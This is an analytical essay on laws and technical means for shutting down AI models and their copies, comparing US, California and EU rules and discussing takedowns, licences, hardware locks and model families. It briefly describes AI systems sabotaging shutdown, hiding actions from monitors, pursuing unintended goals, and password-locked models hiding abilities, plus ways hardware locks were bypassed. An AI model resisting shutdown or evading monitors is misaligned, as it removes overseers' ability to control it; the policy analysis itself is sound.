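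- it operates the technology, or a system that incorporates it;
- it makes the technology available to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism";
- it and its affiliates took in at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year.

The bill's computing test depends on the market price of computation, which falls over time. If the rental price of chips halved, $100 million would buy twice as much computation, and a model just above the threshold could drop below it without any change in what it can do. The bill doesn't specify which date's price to use, though it leaves the calculation to the Secretary of Homeland Security.

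A more serious problem with the federal bill's revenue test is that it could exempt new models. SB 53 counts a company's whole revenue, but the federal bill counts only revenue "from such technology". If each new model counts as a separate technology, a model that Alder launches in March 2027 would be exempt for the rest of that year, because it earned nothing in 2026. It would be covered in 2028 only if it earned $500 million between March and December 2027. The Secretary could avoid this by treating successive versions of Tarn as one technology, and would have reason to, since a new model's dangers are least well known at launch.

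#### What the company must be able to stop

The Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have 90 days after enactment to issue rules. Those rules must require each covered entity to maintain the technical capability to stop inference (running the model to produce answers), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the technology down. The bill does not specify what shutting the technology down involves beyond stopping inference. Unlike SB 1047, it does not mention training.

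The press release says that companies would also have to be able to "throttle" their systems. The bill only says that the Secretary "shall consider" throttling when writing the rules, along with disabling a single capability and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. CISA could consider these measures and still leave them out of the rules.

After determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage also counts. An AI system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights is covered too, but someone stealing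 the weights is not, by itself, a covered incident.

The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Anadolu Agency notes that the company would carry out any shutdown and that the government would have no switch of its own.

#### Whose copies count

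The bill's rules would require a company to be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity" and to shut down "such technology", without limiting these duties to copies that the company controls. If the technology is Tarn, which is also running on thousands of strangers' machines, a literal reader could conclude that Alder must be able to stop those copies too. SB 1047's February 2024 text had the same problem, which California's legislators removed over the following six months.

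The narrower reading, under which Alder is responsible only for its own service, is still the better one. The definition of a covered entity centers on operating and hosting a model, and most of the required controls, such as suspending an account, make sense only for a hosted model. The bill also directs a company that receives an order to notify "to the extent practicable each operator or user", which suggests that the drafters expected there to be other operators whom the company could warn but not shut down. A few more words in the bill could settle the point, but without them Alder's lawyers would have to rely on inference, with up to $20 million a day at stake.

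The duty applies to whoever operates the model, so it can also fall on a company that has never trained one. If a cloud company downloaded Tarn and sold access to it for $600 million a year, it would meet all three conditions and need its own way to stop its copies. This is an advantage over SB 1047, in which a host's duty depended on the size of the cluster and how the customer used it.

A fine-tuned model might also count. The bill covers a system "developed utilizing" more than $100 million of computing power but does not specify who must have used it. If a company spent $30,000 adapting Tarn, the new system's development could be said to include Tarn's original training run. The duty would then apply if the company hosted the system and earned enough from it. This argument is weaker for a distilled model, which has its own weights and was developed using Tarn's answers. Counting Tarn's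 training as part of that development stretches the bill's wording, so a distilled model would probably need to pass the $100 million test itself.

#### Companies that only publish weights

A company that only publishes weights would almost certainly fall outside the bill as written. It runs no service, and it probably earns far less than $500 million from a file it gives away. A download page gives people the model itself, whereas a programming interface or hosted service lets them use a model without receiving it. Even if a download page counted as an "other similar mechanism", the bill would cover the company only if it also operated the technology and met the revenue test.

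The bill gives the Secretary room to change this. Within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, the Secretary must update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology", taking into account "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". The bill doesn't specify whether publishing weights should widen or narrow coverage. The Secretary could decide that published weights are more dangerous because nobody can recall them, and extend coverage to publishers, or decide that a shutdown duty is pointless for copies beyond a publisher's control, and expressly exclude those copies. A court might object if an "update" entirely dropped the requirement to operate a model. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would decide which companies and models the bill covers, so whether it covers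 open-weight developers would depend heavily on that first rule.

The only exemption is for an entity that operates or offers a covered technology "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". A university that hosts Tarn for research would qualify, as would a laboratory that publishes weights under a licence forbidding commercial use. The exemption depends on permitted use, regardless of what a model can do or how many people hold it. Because the text says "a covered technology", a literal reader could argue that a large company is fully exempt if it offers one research-only model alongside its commercial ones, though the drafters can hardly have meant that.

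#### An audit after the emergency

The bill requires no trial shutdown, so a company would not have to show that its shutdown mechanism works until an emergency. Once the company confirms that it has carried out an emergency order, the Secretary must verify this "through audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review". That is stronger than anything in SB 1047, because the government would check an actual shutdown. Within 180 days of enactment, CISA must also publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could recommend regular drills.

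Two other provisions weaken the incentive to test. A covered incident must happen outside "structured testing", so a company would not have to report that its model resisted shutdown during a drill. And a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a fault found in a drill, and it rewards a company for looking for faults. But as worded, it could also excuse a company whose switch failed during a real emergency and was fixed three weeks later.

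The exclusion of testing also affects the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill. The breach began during an evaluation and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) questions whether the bill would apply to such an incident.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, 2026, when Broadband Breakfast published that article. House Democrats had elected Lieu chair of their caucus eight days earlier, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027. If Congress does not, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would as introduced stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements on AI developers. Such requirements make up most of SB 53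 and the RAISE Act.

### The EU's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It lets the European Commission request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where necessary and appropriate. A provider is anyone who develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The Act's explanatory recitals list direct download as one way of putting a model on the market, so Alder becomes a provider when it publishes Tarn's weights for users in Europe.

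The Commission's AI Office can first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the model poses a systemic risk, the Commission can accept binding commitments instead of going further. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a "request" risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

#### Recalling a file

Restriction and withdrawal are fairly easy to apply to a model's weights. Alder could block European visitors from its download page, or take the page down. Recall is harder to apply. The Act defines it only for AI systems, the finished products that people build around models, as any measure "aiming to achieve" a system's return to the provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable its use.

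A carmaker can recall a car because each car is a single object and a register usually shows who owns it. Someone who returned a file of weights could keep a copy, and Alder has no register of the 20,000 people who downloaded its weights. If the Commission asked Alder to recall Tarn, Alder could stop serving European customers from its own 500 copies, instruct the hospital group to stop, write to every company known to use the weights, and post a notice asking everyone else to delete them. It might not be able to revoke downloaders' permission to use the weights. The Apache 2.0 licence, a common choice for open-weight models, grants rights that are expressly irrevocable.

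Whether Alder would then have complied depends on whether a recall requires only an effort or a result. The phrase "aiming to achieve" suggests that an effort is enough, as does the fact that a fine requires intent or negligence. A provider that does everything in its power and fails has not defied the request and, on most views, has not been negligent. On this reading, Alder could comply with the Commission's request even if most downloaded copies of Tarn kept running. The request would also cover only the EU market, so a user in Lyon could still download the file from a host outside the EU.

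National authorities have a separate power to order businesses that supply or use an AI system that presents a risk to withdraw or recall it. If the start-up sold its version of Tarn in France as part of a dangerous product, the French authority could act against the start-up directly. The EU's arrangement is therefore broader than anything in the US texts, although an authority still has to find the business before it can act.

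The Commission does not appear to have used its recall power yet. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2, 2026.

#### How far the open-source exemptions go

Providers do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies building on a model if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a model does not qualify as open-source if its licence forbids commercial use or if the provider charges for it.

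The exemption does not cover the recall power, which applies to all providers of general-purpose models. It also does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53, so a model as large as Tarn would be well above it. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures, but they need not show that they can stop the models.

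The Act does require a stop button, but it gives control to whoever is using the product, not to the model's developer. A high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, will have to let the person overseeing it interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

#### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that fine-tunes Tarn may become a provider itself. The Act's recitals limit such a company's duties to the modification it made, but the Act does not specify how large a modification has to be to make the company a provider. The Commission's non-binding 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model, which is somewhat higher than the threshold in SB 1047's June 2024 draft.

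Ordinary fine-tuning, as in Howard's example, uses less than a thousandth of the computation that would make the developer a provider. The start-up that sells its own version of Tarn would therefore have no duties as a model provider, and the Commission could not request that it recall that version. Alder is a provider, but it did not make that version and cannot stop it. The Act does not settle whether a recall of Tarn includes its fine-tunes. A national authority could still act if the start-up's product presented a risk.

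The Act has no special rule for distillation, so the maker of a distilled model is its provider if the model is general-purpose and on the EU market. The recitals count the generation of synthetic training data towards a model's total computation, so the computation that produced Tarn's answers might count towards the total for a student model trained on them, but the computation used to train Tarn would not.

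### The answers side by side

The table shows how each text treats a developer that both hosts a model and publishes its weights. "Unstated" means the wording does not settle this.

| | SB 53 (California, enacted) | RAISE Act as amended (New York, enforced from January 2027) | AI Kill Switch Act (federal bill, in committee) | EU AI Act (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company be able to stop? | Nothing, unless its own framework promises a stop | No shutdown duty | Inference, user access, particular accounts and the technology as a whole | No standing capability for models; the Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
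| Whose copies count? | No shutdown duty, though incident reports may concern other people's copies | No shutdown duty | Unstated; probably those the company operates | Unstated; a recall may extend to downloads, probably as a duty of effort |
| Are derivatives covered? | Only if the modifier itself used more than 10^26 operations | Probably as in California | Unstated; a hosted fine-tune may count if it earns enough | The modifier becomes a provider at about a third of the original computation |
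| Are distilled models covered? | Only above the same threshold | Probably only above the same threshold; the 2025 text covered those costing over $5 million | Probably only if their own computing cost exceeds $100 million | Yes, as models in their own right, if general-purpose |
| Must anyone test the stop? | No | No | No drill; an audit follows an emergency order | No, for models |

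## Stopping copies that other people hold

Existing copies of an open-weight model keep running after the developer takes down its download page. Stopping them depends on the websites that host other copies, the cloud companies whose machines run them, or the people who hold them. Researchers have also tried to build protections into the weights or the chips so that developers would depend less on others' cooperation.

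### Four withdrawals

Meta lost control of its LLaMA language models within about a week in 2023. It announced them on February 24 and sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. By early March someone had posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files over BitTorrent. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the weights or tools for fetching them. The notices removed some copies, but BitTorrent has no central host that Meta could notify. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

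404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that in April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and they uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub. By then OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, had also put WizardLM-2 online. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* still invited readers to try the model after Microsoft had withdrawn it. OctoAI listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the Mistral AI model that Microsoft had fine-tuned, so a search of its catalogue for "WizardLM" might have missed it.

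The company Runway put the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022, and it stayed on its original page for almost two years. Another company, Stability AI, at first asked the site to take it down as leaked intellectual property. According to Hugging Face's *Report : Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion thread, the site flagged the page while it waited for a formal legal request, and Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the complaint.

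Later pressure to withdraw the model arose from a more serious problem, child abuse images in LAION, a dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and similar models. The Stanford researcher David Thiel reported the images in December 2023 and, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce such imagery. Runway deleted its page in late August 2024 and described this as a planned retirement of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. When the user aki0327 asked on Hugging Face's forum why the download had stopped working, another user replied with the address of a page holding the same content. Another copy, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, was online in August 2026, with a notice that it mirrored the deprecated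 original.

Google's removal of Gemma, a family of open-weight language models, in 2025 was narrower. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn accused the model of defaming her with a false claim. On October 31, Google announced that it had removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and said it had never meant the model for consumers. Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface and, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, download the weights. Users in a later forum thread, *Gemma 3 API not working*, reported that Gemma 3 had also stopped answering through the interface, while the newer Gemma 4 still worked, but this would not have affected copies of Gemma 3 that people had already downloaded.

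Blackburn's office told VentureBeat that AI companies should shut models down "until you can control it" (*Developers beware*). Google could not have met that demand by closing all its own Gemma services, because other people held copies of the models.

Nobody counted the copies that kept running in these cases, so the cases can't show how much a withdrawal reduces use. They probably also make withdrawal look less effective than it is, because a model that reappears attracts more attention than one that people forget. Google and Runway also do not seem to have been trying to stop downloaded copies. But these caveats do not easily account for the WizardLM-2 case, in which Microsoft withdrew the model within hours, about as fast as a developer could hope to, and was still too late to stop copies from spreading.

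### What a download site can remove

A site such as Hugging Face can delete a page within minutes of deciding to, and nobody can then download the weights from that address. This may also disrupt some existing users. For example, the start-up that sells a fine-tuned Tarn might have its servers download the file from Hugging Face whenever it adds a machine. After the deletion, its running machines would keep working, but it could not add more until an engineer pointed the system to another copy.

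The site then has to find the other copies. It can compute a short fingerprint of Alder's file and search for matching files, which will find exact duplicates under any name. A compressed or fine-tuned version has different weights, and so a different fingerprint. To find those versions, the site has to rely on uploaders' descriptions, user reports, or slower comparisons of the weights themselves.

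Removing models from one site can also lead users to upload them to another. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that recreate real people's likenesses after pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The payment processors had more influence over Civitai than most of the models' makers could have had, but they could pressure only sites that needed to take payments.

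#### California's duty on hosting platforms

California will soon require download sites to refuse some models. AB 853, a 2025 law, added this duty to the state's AI Transparency Act, which mainly covers labelling of synthetic images, video and audio. From January 1, 2027, hosting platforms may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that leaves out the labels the Act requires (Mayer Brown, 2025). The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* defines a hosting platform as any website or application that offers a system's source code or weights for download by a California resident. It sets no minimum size, so a university's download page could count.

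In August 2026, the software blog The Build noted that the Act applied only to providers with more than a million monthly users, perhaps a dozen companies. A later bill, SB 1000, has since removed that threshold, so platforms will also have to consider models from small developers and hobbyists. National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026) confirms that the bill took effect when the governor signed it on September 30. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

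How much this removes will depend on how "knowingly" is interpreted. A platform that receives a detailed complaint about a model can hardly claim ignorance, but the law does not clearly require it to test every upload. The Build predicts that platforms' lawyers will choose blunt measures over careful assessment, such as filtering uploads, blocking visitors from California, or accepting weights only from people who attest that they comply. Blocking by location would leave the file available to everyone else.

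It is also unclear whether any open-weight image model can comply. The label must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, but the duty applies only "to the extent technically feasible". Someone who holds the weights can change the model to stop adding the label. As The Build points out, either the feasibility clause excuses open-weight models from most of the requirement, or the law makes them illegal to publish in California. The first reading seems more likely, because if the Legislature had meant to ban a whole method of release, it would probably have said so.

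The law is useful for shutdown mainly as an example of how a removal duty might work. It would not help Alder withdraw Tarn, because a model that produces only text has nothing to label, and the platform's duty depends on missing labels, not on a developer's decision that a model is dangerous. If Alder asked sites to remove every copy of Tarn, each would still decide under its own rules.

### What a cloud company can stop

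Cloud companies can end a running computation, which download sites cannot do. How precisely they can do it depends on what they sell. A service like OctoAI loads the model itself and lets customers send it requests, so it knows which models it runs and can remove one for every customer at once. A company that rents out whole machines lets customers load their own software. It can switch those machines off, but it may not know whether they are running Tarn, another model or unrelated software.

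To stop the start-up's service, Alder first has to find out which company rents the start-up its machines, then persuade that company that the start-up has broken the rental terms or the law. The host can then suspend the account, which stops every copy on it and everything else the start-up runs there. If the start-up has kept a backup of its weights, it can open an account with another host and load them again.

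The case of the social network Parler gives some idea of how long such a stop lasts. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud business cut off Parler with about a day's notice, saying that the network had failed to deal with posts that encouraged violence. Parler was offline for about a month before it returned with another host. It was a large public service with a lot of data to move, and several other suppliers had dropped it at the same time. A small company with one file of weights and ordinary software could probably move much faster, unless the chips it needed were scarce.

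Cloud companies in the United States mostly have no duty to stop a dangerous model at its developer's request. SB 1047 would have required the largest ones to be able to cut off heavy users, and the AI Kill Switch Act would cover only a host that itself offers a model and earns at least $500 million from it. Until such a law passes, a host stops a model if its contract allows this and it chooses to, or if a court orders it to. It may hesitate to cut off a paying customer that denies the accusation.

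This route covers the most demanding uses, because large models need expensive chips that few people own. It does not cover a hobbyist's compressed copy at home, a hospital group's own servers, or a host in a country whose courts ignore the request. A thief who rents a few machines under a false name and keeps the model's output private is also hard to find this way.

### Ending a licence

A former licensee that keeps using a model may be breaking a contract or infringing copyright, but the developer still cannot switch off the licensee's machines. Licence termination is therefore a way to pressure people whom the developer can identify and who have something to lose in court.

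Many licences, including Apache 2.0, cannot be ended while the user complies with them. Meta's licence for Llama 3 allows Meta to terminate it if the user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. Meta could not use this clause against a user who had kept to the terms, even if it discovered that the model itself was dangerous. Google's terms for earlier Gemma models went further and reserved a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but Google has no way to remotely restrict the use of weights that someone has already downloaded.

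A developer could write a licence with a recall clause requiring every user to stop using the model when notified, but the notice would still have to reach them. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled, because a computer produces them automatically. If copyright does not protect them, the licence is only a contract, which would bind someone who agreed to it on the developer's website but might not bind someone who got the file from a friend.

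#### The dispute over California's revocation clause

California has tried three versions of a duty for providers to act against licensees. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally required a provider to revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee had altered a system so that it could no longer add the required labels. The licensee then had to stop using the system.

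The July 2026 draft of SB 1000 shortened the period to 72 hours and extended the licensee's duty to copies and modified versions. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs opposed it. They argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable by design, because developers could not safely build on code that its author might later take back. They also said revocation was unnecessary because the law already applied directly to anyone who modified a system and offered it to the public. They wanted California to accept a notice to downstream users about good practice instead, as a European code of practice does.

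Kühn (2026) replied for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*. He conceded that simple licences such as MIT are irrevocable but pointed out that they let a distributor add terms, which could include compliance with the Act. Licences of the GPL family, which require people to share modified versions on the same terms, already end automatically when someone breaks them. Version 3 of the GPL also bars people from distributing the software if another law makes it impossible for them to comply with the licence. Kühn added that the dispute mattered little because none of the widely used generative systems was free software.

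His argument works better for future releases than for past ones. Alder can add a compliance term to the next version of Tarn, but the 20,000 people who downloaded the current version under Apache 2.0 already have permission to use it. A safety withdrawal also usually happens because the developer has changed its mind, which is different from ending a licence for breach.

WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that works with video evidence, supported the clause for a more practical reason. Once a licensee has modified a system to remove its labels, the provider's own compliance protects nobody, and WITNESS argued that terminating the license was then the only tool left. This describes the provider's position fairly, but termination still works only if the licensee obeys it.

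The enacted version is a compromise. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has modified a system so that it no longer complies has 72 hours to either end the licensee's authorisation or notify the licensee of the problem. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using and offering it, including any copy or modified version, and must report what it did. If the licensee fails to report, or reports that it did neither, the provider must tell the Attorney General. Providers do not have to monitor their licensees.

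Giving notice largely avoids the conflict with irrevocable licences, because the duty to stop now comes from the statute. It also brings in someone who can go to court. But it is much slower than Alder's shutdown of its own 500 copies, which took four minutes. If Tarn produced images and Alder learned that the start-up had removed the labels, seven days could pass before the start-up had to fix or stop its version, even if both companies obeyed the law.

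A drafting error may make the law harder to enforce against a licensee. The Build points out that in the August draft, the clause allowing a court to issue an injunction against a licensee still cited the old location of a subdivision that the bill had moved. If the Legislature did not correct this before passage, a judge would have to decide whether to overlook the mistake. The law also does nothing about anonymous users such as the hobbyist and the thief.

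### Locks that limit what a model will do

All these routes depend on someone else's cooperation, so researchers have looked for protection that stays with the copy. Weights are only numbers and cannot contact a server or check a licence, so a lock has to be in the values of those numbers, in how the developer stores the file, or in the machine that runs it.

Safeguards built into a model's weights limit what it can be made to do. Most released models have had safety training, which teaches them to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can undo this with little compute. Developers of tamper-resistant weights try to make the safeguards harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) simulated attacks during training. They repeatedly fine-tuned a temporary copy of the model on harmful material, then adjusted the original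 so that the same fine-tuning would have less effect. They reported that the protection lasted through hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this and another method in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the test procedure could make a safeguard look much less durable. A developer who reports that a safeguard survived an attack has therefore shown only that it survived that attack as it was run in the test.

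The most encouraging test of 2025 involved removing dangerous material from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. They then fine-tuned the models on such material to see how quickly they would learn it. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of biological-threat text, more than ten times as long as earlier methods lasted. Filtering did not harm performance on unrelated tasks.

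The original training used about 550 billion tokens, so the longest attack used roughly 0.05 per cent as many, slightly more than the 0.03 per cent in Howard's example of ordinary fine-tuning. The filtering therefore held against an attacker using a normal amount of fine-tuning, which is progress, but the test does not show whether it would hold against one who used a hundred times as much. The models were also small by current standards. They could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection if a user can supply a textbook or connect the model to a search engine.

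A developer can also train a model to hide an ability until the user enters a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, mainly to test whether evaluators could uncover hidden abilities. Training on a few good examples was often enough to unlock the ability without the password. A password lock would be a much weaker security measure than filtering, because the knowledge is still in the weights.

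None of these locks would help Alder stop Tarn. A model without knowledge of biological weapons can still write malicious code or run a fraudulent business, and it keeps running after its developer asks everyone to turn it off. The locks can reduce the harm from copies that nobody can stop, which may matter more in practice, but Alder would have to choose the right dangers to guard against and apply the locks before release.

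### Locks that could stop a model running

A developer can control whether a copy runs by encrypting the weights. The file is then useless without a key, so the developer can safely let anyone download it. But to run the model on an ordinary computer, an authorised user must first decrypt the weights into the computer's memory. Whoever controls that computer can then copy the decrypted weights and run them without a key.

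Secure hardware is meant to close this gap. Some recent processors and AI chips can keep data in a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner is not supposed to read. If Alder supplied Tarn to the hospital group in this form, the arrangement would work roughly as follows:

1. The hospital downloads the encrypted weights.
2. Its chip signs a statement, with a secret that the manufacturer placed in it, about which chip it is and which software it is running.
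3. Alder's server checks the statement and sends a key that only the protected area can use.
4. The chip decrypts the weights there and runs the model.
5. The permission expires after, say, 24 hours, and the chip has to ask again.

Alder could then stop the hospital's copy by refusing the next renewal, without anyone at the hospital touching the servers. The copy would stop within a day. Alder could choose a shorter renewal period, but then an hour's fault in its server could take down a tool that doctors were using. An intruder who stole only the encrypted file could not run the model.

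The protection is weakest against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published a physical attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted secrets from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors. They could also fake the evidence that an Nvidia AI chip was running in protected mode. Manufacturers generally don't claim that these features resist physical attacks. A thief renting machines in a guarded data centre would have trouble using such an attack, but a holder who owns the hardware could keep trying until it worked, and the decrypted weights could then run anywhere.

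Secure hardware also makes it harder for a cloud company to stop a copy of a model, because the protection that hides the weights from the host also hides which model a customer is running. If the start-up used such hardware, the host might have only Alder's word that the machines were running Tarn.

An encrypted model with a renewable key is closer to a hosted model that runs on the customer's premises than to an open-weight model. People can download the file, but they cannot inspect the weights, fine-tune them freely or keep them running if Alder goes bankrupt. This arrangement may be a good trade-off for a company that would otherwise license its weights to hospitals and banks.

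#### Chips that need a licence

Another proposal puts the lock in the chip, so it applies to any model the chip runs. The RAND report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) describes "offline licensing", in which a chip carries out a set amount of computation and then needs a new licence to continue. A regulator or manufacturer signs the licence, and the owner can load it from a file, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection. If nobody renews the licence, the chip stops or slows down.

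In principle, chip licensing could stop holders whom no contract covers, since a thief running Tarn on licensed chips would need renewals. But the issuer would have to know that the chips' owner was running Tarn, and a simple counter doesn't identify which model is running. Refusing the licence would also stop all the owner's other work on those chips. A chip that detected particular models would allow a more precise refusal, but it would need more information about what people were running. Chips already in use have no such lock, so the proposal would take years to have much effect even if manufacturers adopted it now.

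In February 2021 Nvidia launched a graphics card with a built-in limit that slowed it down when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more cards would go to gamers. The following month Nvidia mistakenly released a test version of its software that removed the limit. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that it had fully unlocked most of the restricted cards. The limit had held, with interruptions, for a little over a year against people with a strong financial motive to break it. A lock designed for national security would presumably be better protected, but it would also attract better-funded opponents.

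### The case against a built-in remote stop

If a government required every published model to come with a remote stop, the stop would have to be in the program that loads the weights or in the hardware, because it could not be in the weights themselves. Whoever held the signing key for the stop could then turn off every compliant copy in the world. An attacker who stole that key, or a hostile state that obtained it by force, could simultaneously turn off the model for all the hospitals and electricity companies that depended on it, without breaking into any of them.

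Nvidia made this argument about chips in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* It compared built-in kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. The government would have held spare keys to every device. Researchers found flaws in the design, and few people bought it. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing kill switches, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington could disable. Its security point is still valid, and this kind of access can cause harm even without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, because so many organisations had let one supplier update their machines directly.

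Supporters of on-chip controls reply that these require neither covert monitoring of users nor insecure back doors (Aarne, Fist and Withers, *Secure, Governable Chips*, 2024). An offline licence, for instance, expires on its own and accepts no outside commands. Its designers can publish how it works so that others can look for flaws, and they can require several independent bodies to sign a refusal, so that one stolen key is not enough. Phones and computers already accept updates signed by their manufacturers, and most people tolerate that risk.

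These replies deal with part of the problem. An intruder cannot trigger the expiry of a licence, but could get the same result a little later by disabling the office that issues renewals. Requiring several signatures makes misuse harder, but it also slows an emergency stop. The comparison with updates is fair for a phone, but owners can often postpone an update, and a stop they could postpone would be of little use against a dangerous model.

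The other worry is censorship. Decisions about removing models are already uneven and sometimes political. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the site took down several models that made the Chinese president appear to sing, one of which a co-founder removed, but kept similar models of President Biden. Hugging Face was banned in China at the time. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio after a senator complained about what the model had said about her. In both cases people could still get the same model or similar ones elsewhere. A universal stop would prevent that, and a government that disliked a model's answers would have a strong reason to ask for the stop to be used.

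A law could narrow the danger by limiting the stop to defined emergencies and requiring court approval and public disclosure of every use. That would probably work tolerably well in a country with independent courts. But the law would not bind other governments, which could demand the same access from any developer that sold in their countries.

The strongest objection to a remote stop in public models seems to be that the copies that most need stopping would run without it. Anyone able to edit the short program that runs the model could delete the check, and a thief or a criminal group would do so at once. The hospital group and the bank would leave it in place, and so would carry the risk of a stolen key or a mistaken order. This objection is much weaker where the holder has agreed to the stop and runs the model on secure hardware in a guarded data centre. Alder could reasonably insist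 on a stop there, and could include that copy in its next shutdown test.

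## Fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions

Many of the copies that a developer cannot shut down are altered versions of its model. People compress a published model, fine-tune it, merge it with others or train new models on its answers, then publish the resulting models. A regulator or cloud company that wants to shut down these versions first has to recognise them. Anyone who relies on the developer's safety tests also needs to know whether the test results still hold for the altered version.

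Suppose Tarn belongs to a family of five models:

- Tarn, the model that Alder published;
- Tarn Lite, a compressed copy that a stranger uploaded;
- Tarn Legal, the start-up's fine-tune, which drafts contracts;
- Tarn Mix, the hobbyist's merge, which averages the weights of Tarn and Tarn Legal;
- Heron, the small model that Alder's former customer trained on Tarn's answers.

### How large model families get

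People who upload a model to Hugging Face can fill in a tag naming the model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to draw family trees across 1.86 million models. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were compressed copies and five were fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had children of their own. Some other lineages ran to nearly 40 generations.

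Users often get a model from someone other than its developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of 851,000 models that accounted for 97.6 per cent of Hugging Face's downloads, describes a new layer of intermediaries who compress and adapt other people's models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek. Many of Tarn's users would not notice if Alder took down its download page, because they got the model elsewhere.

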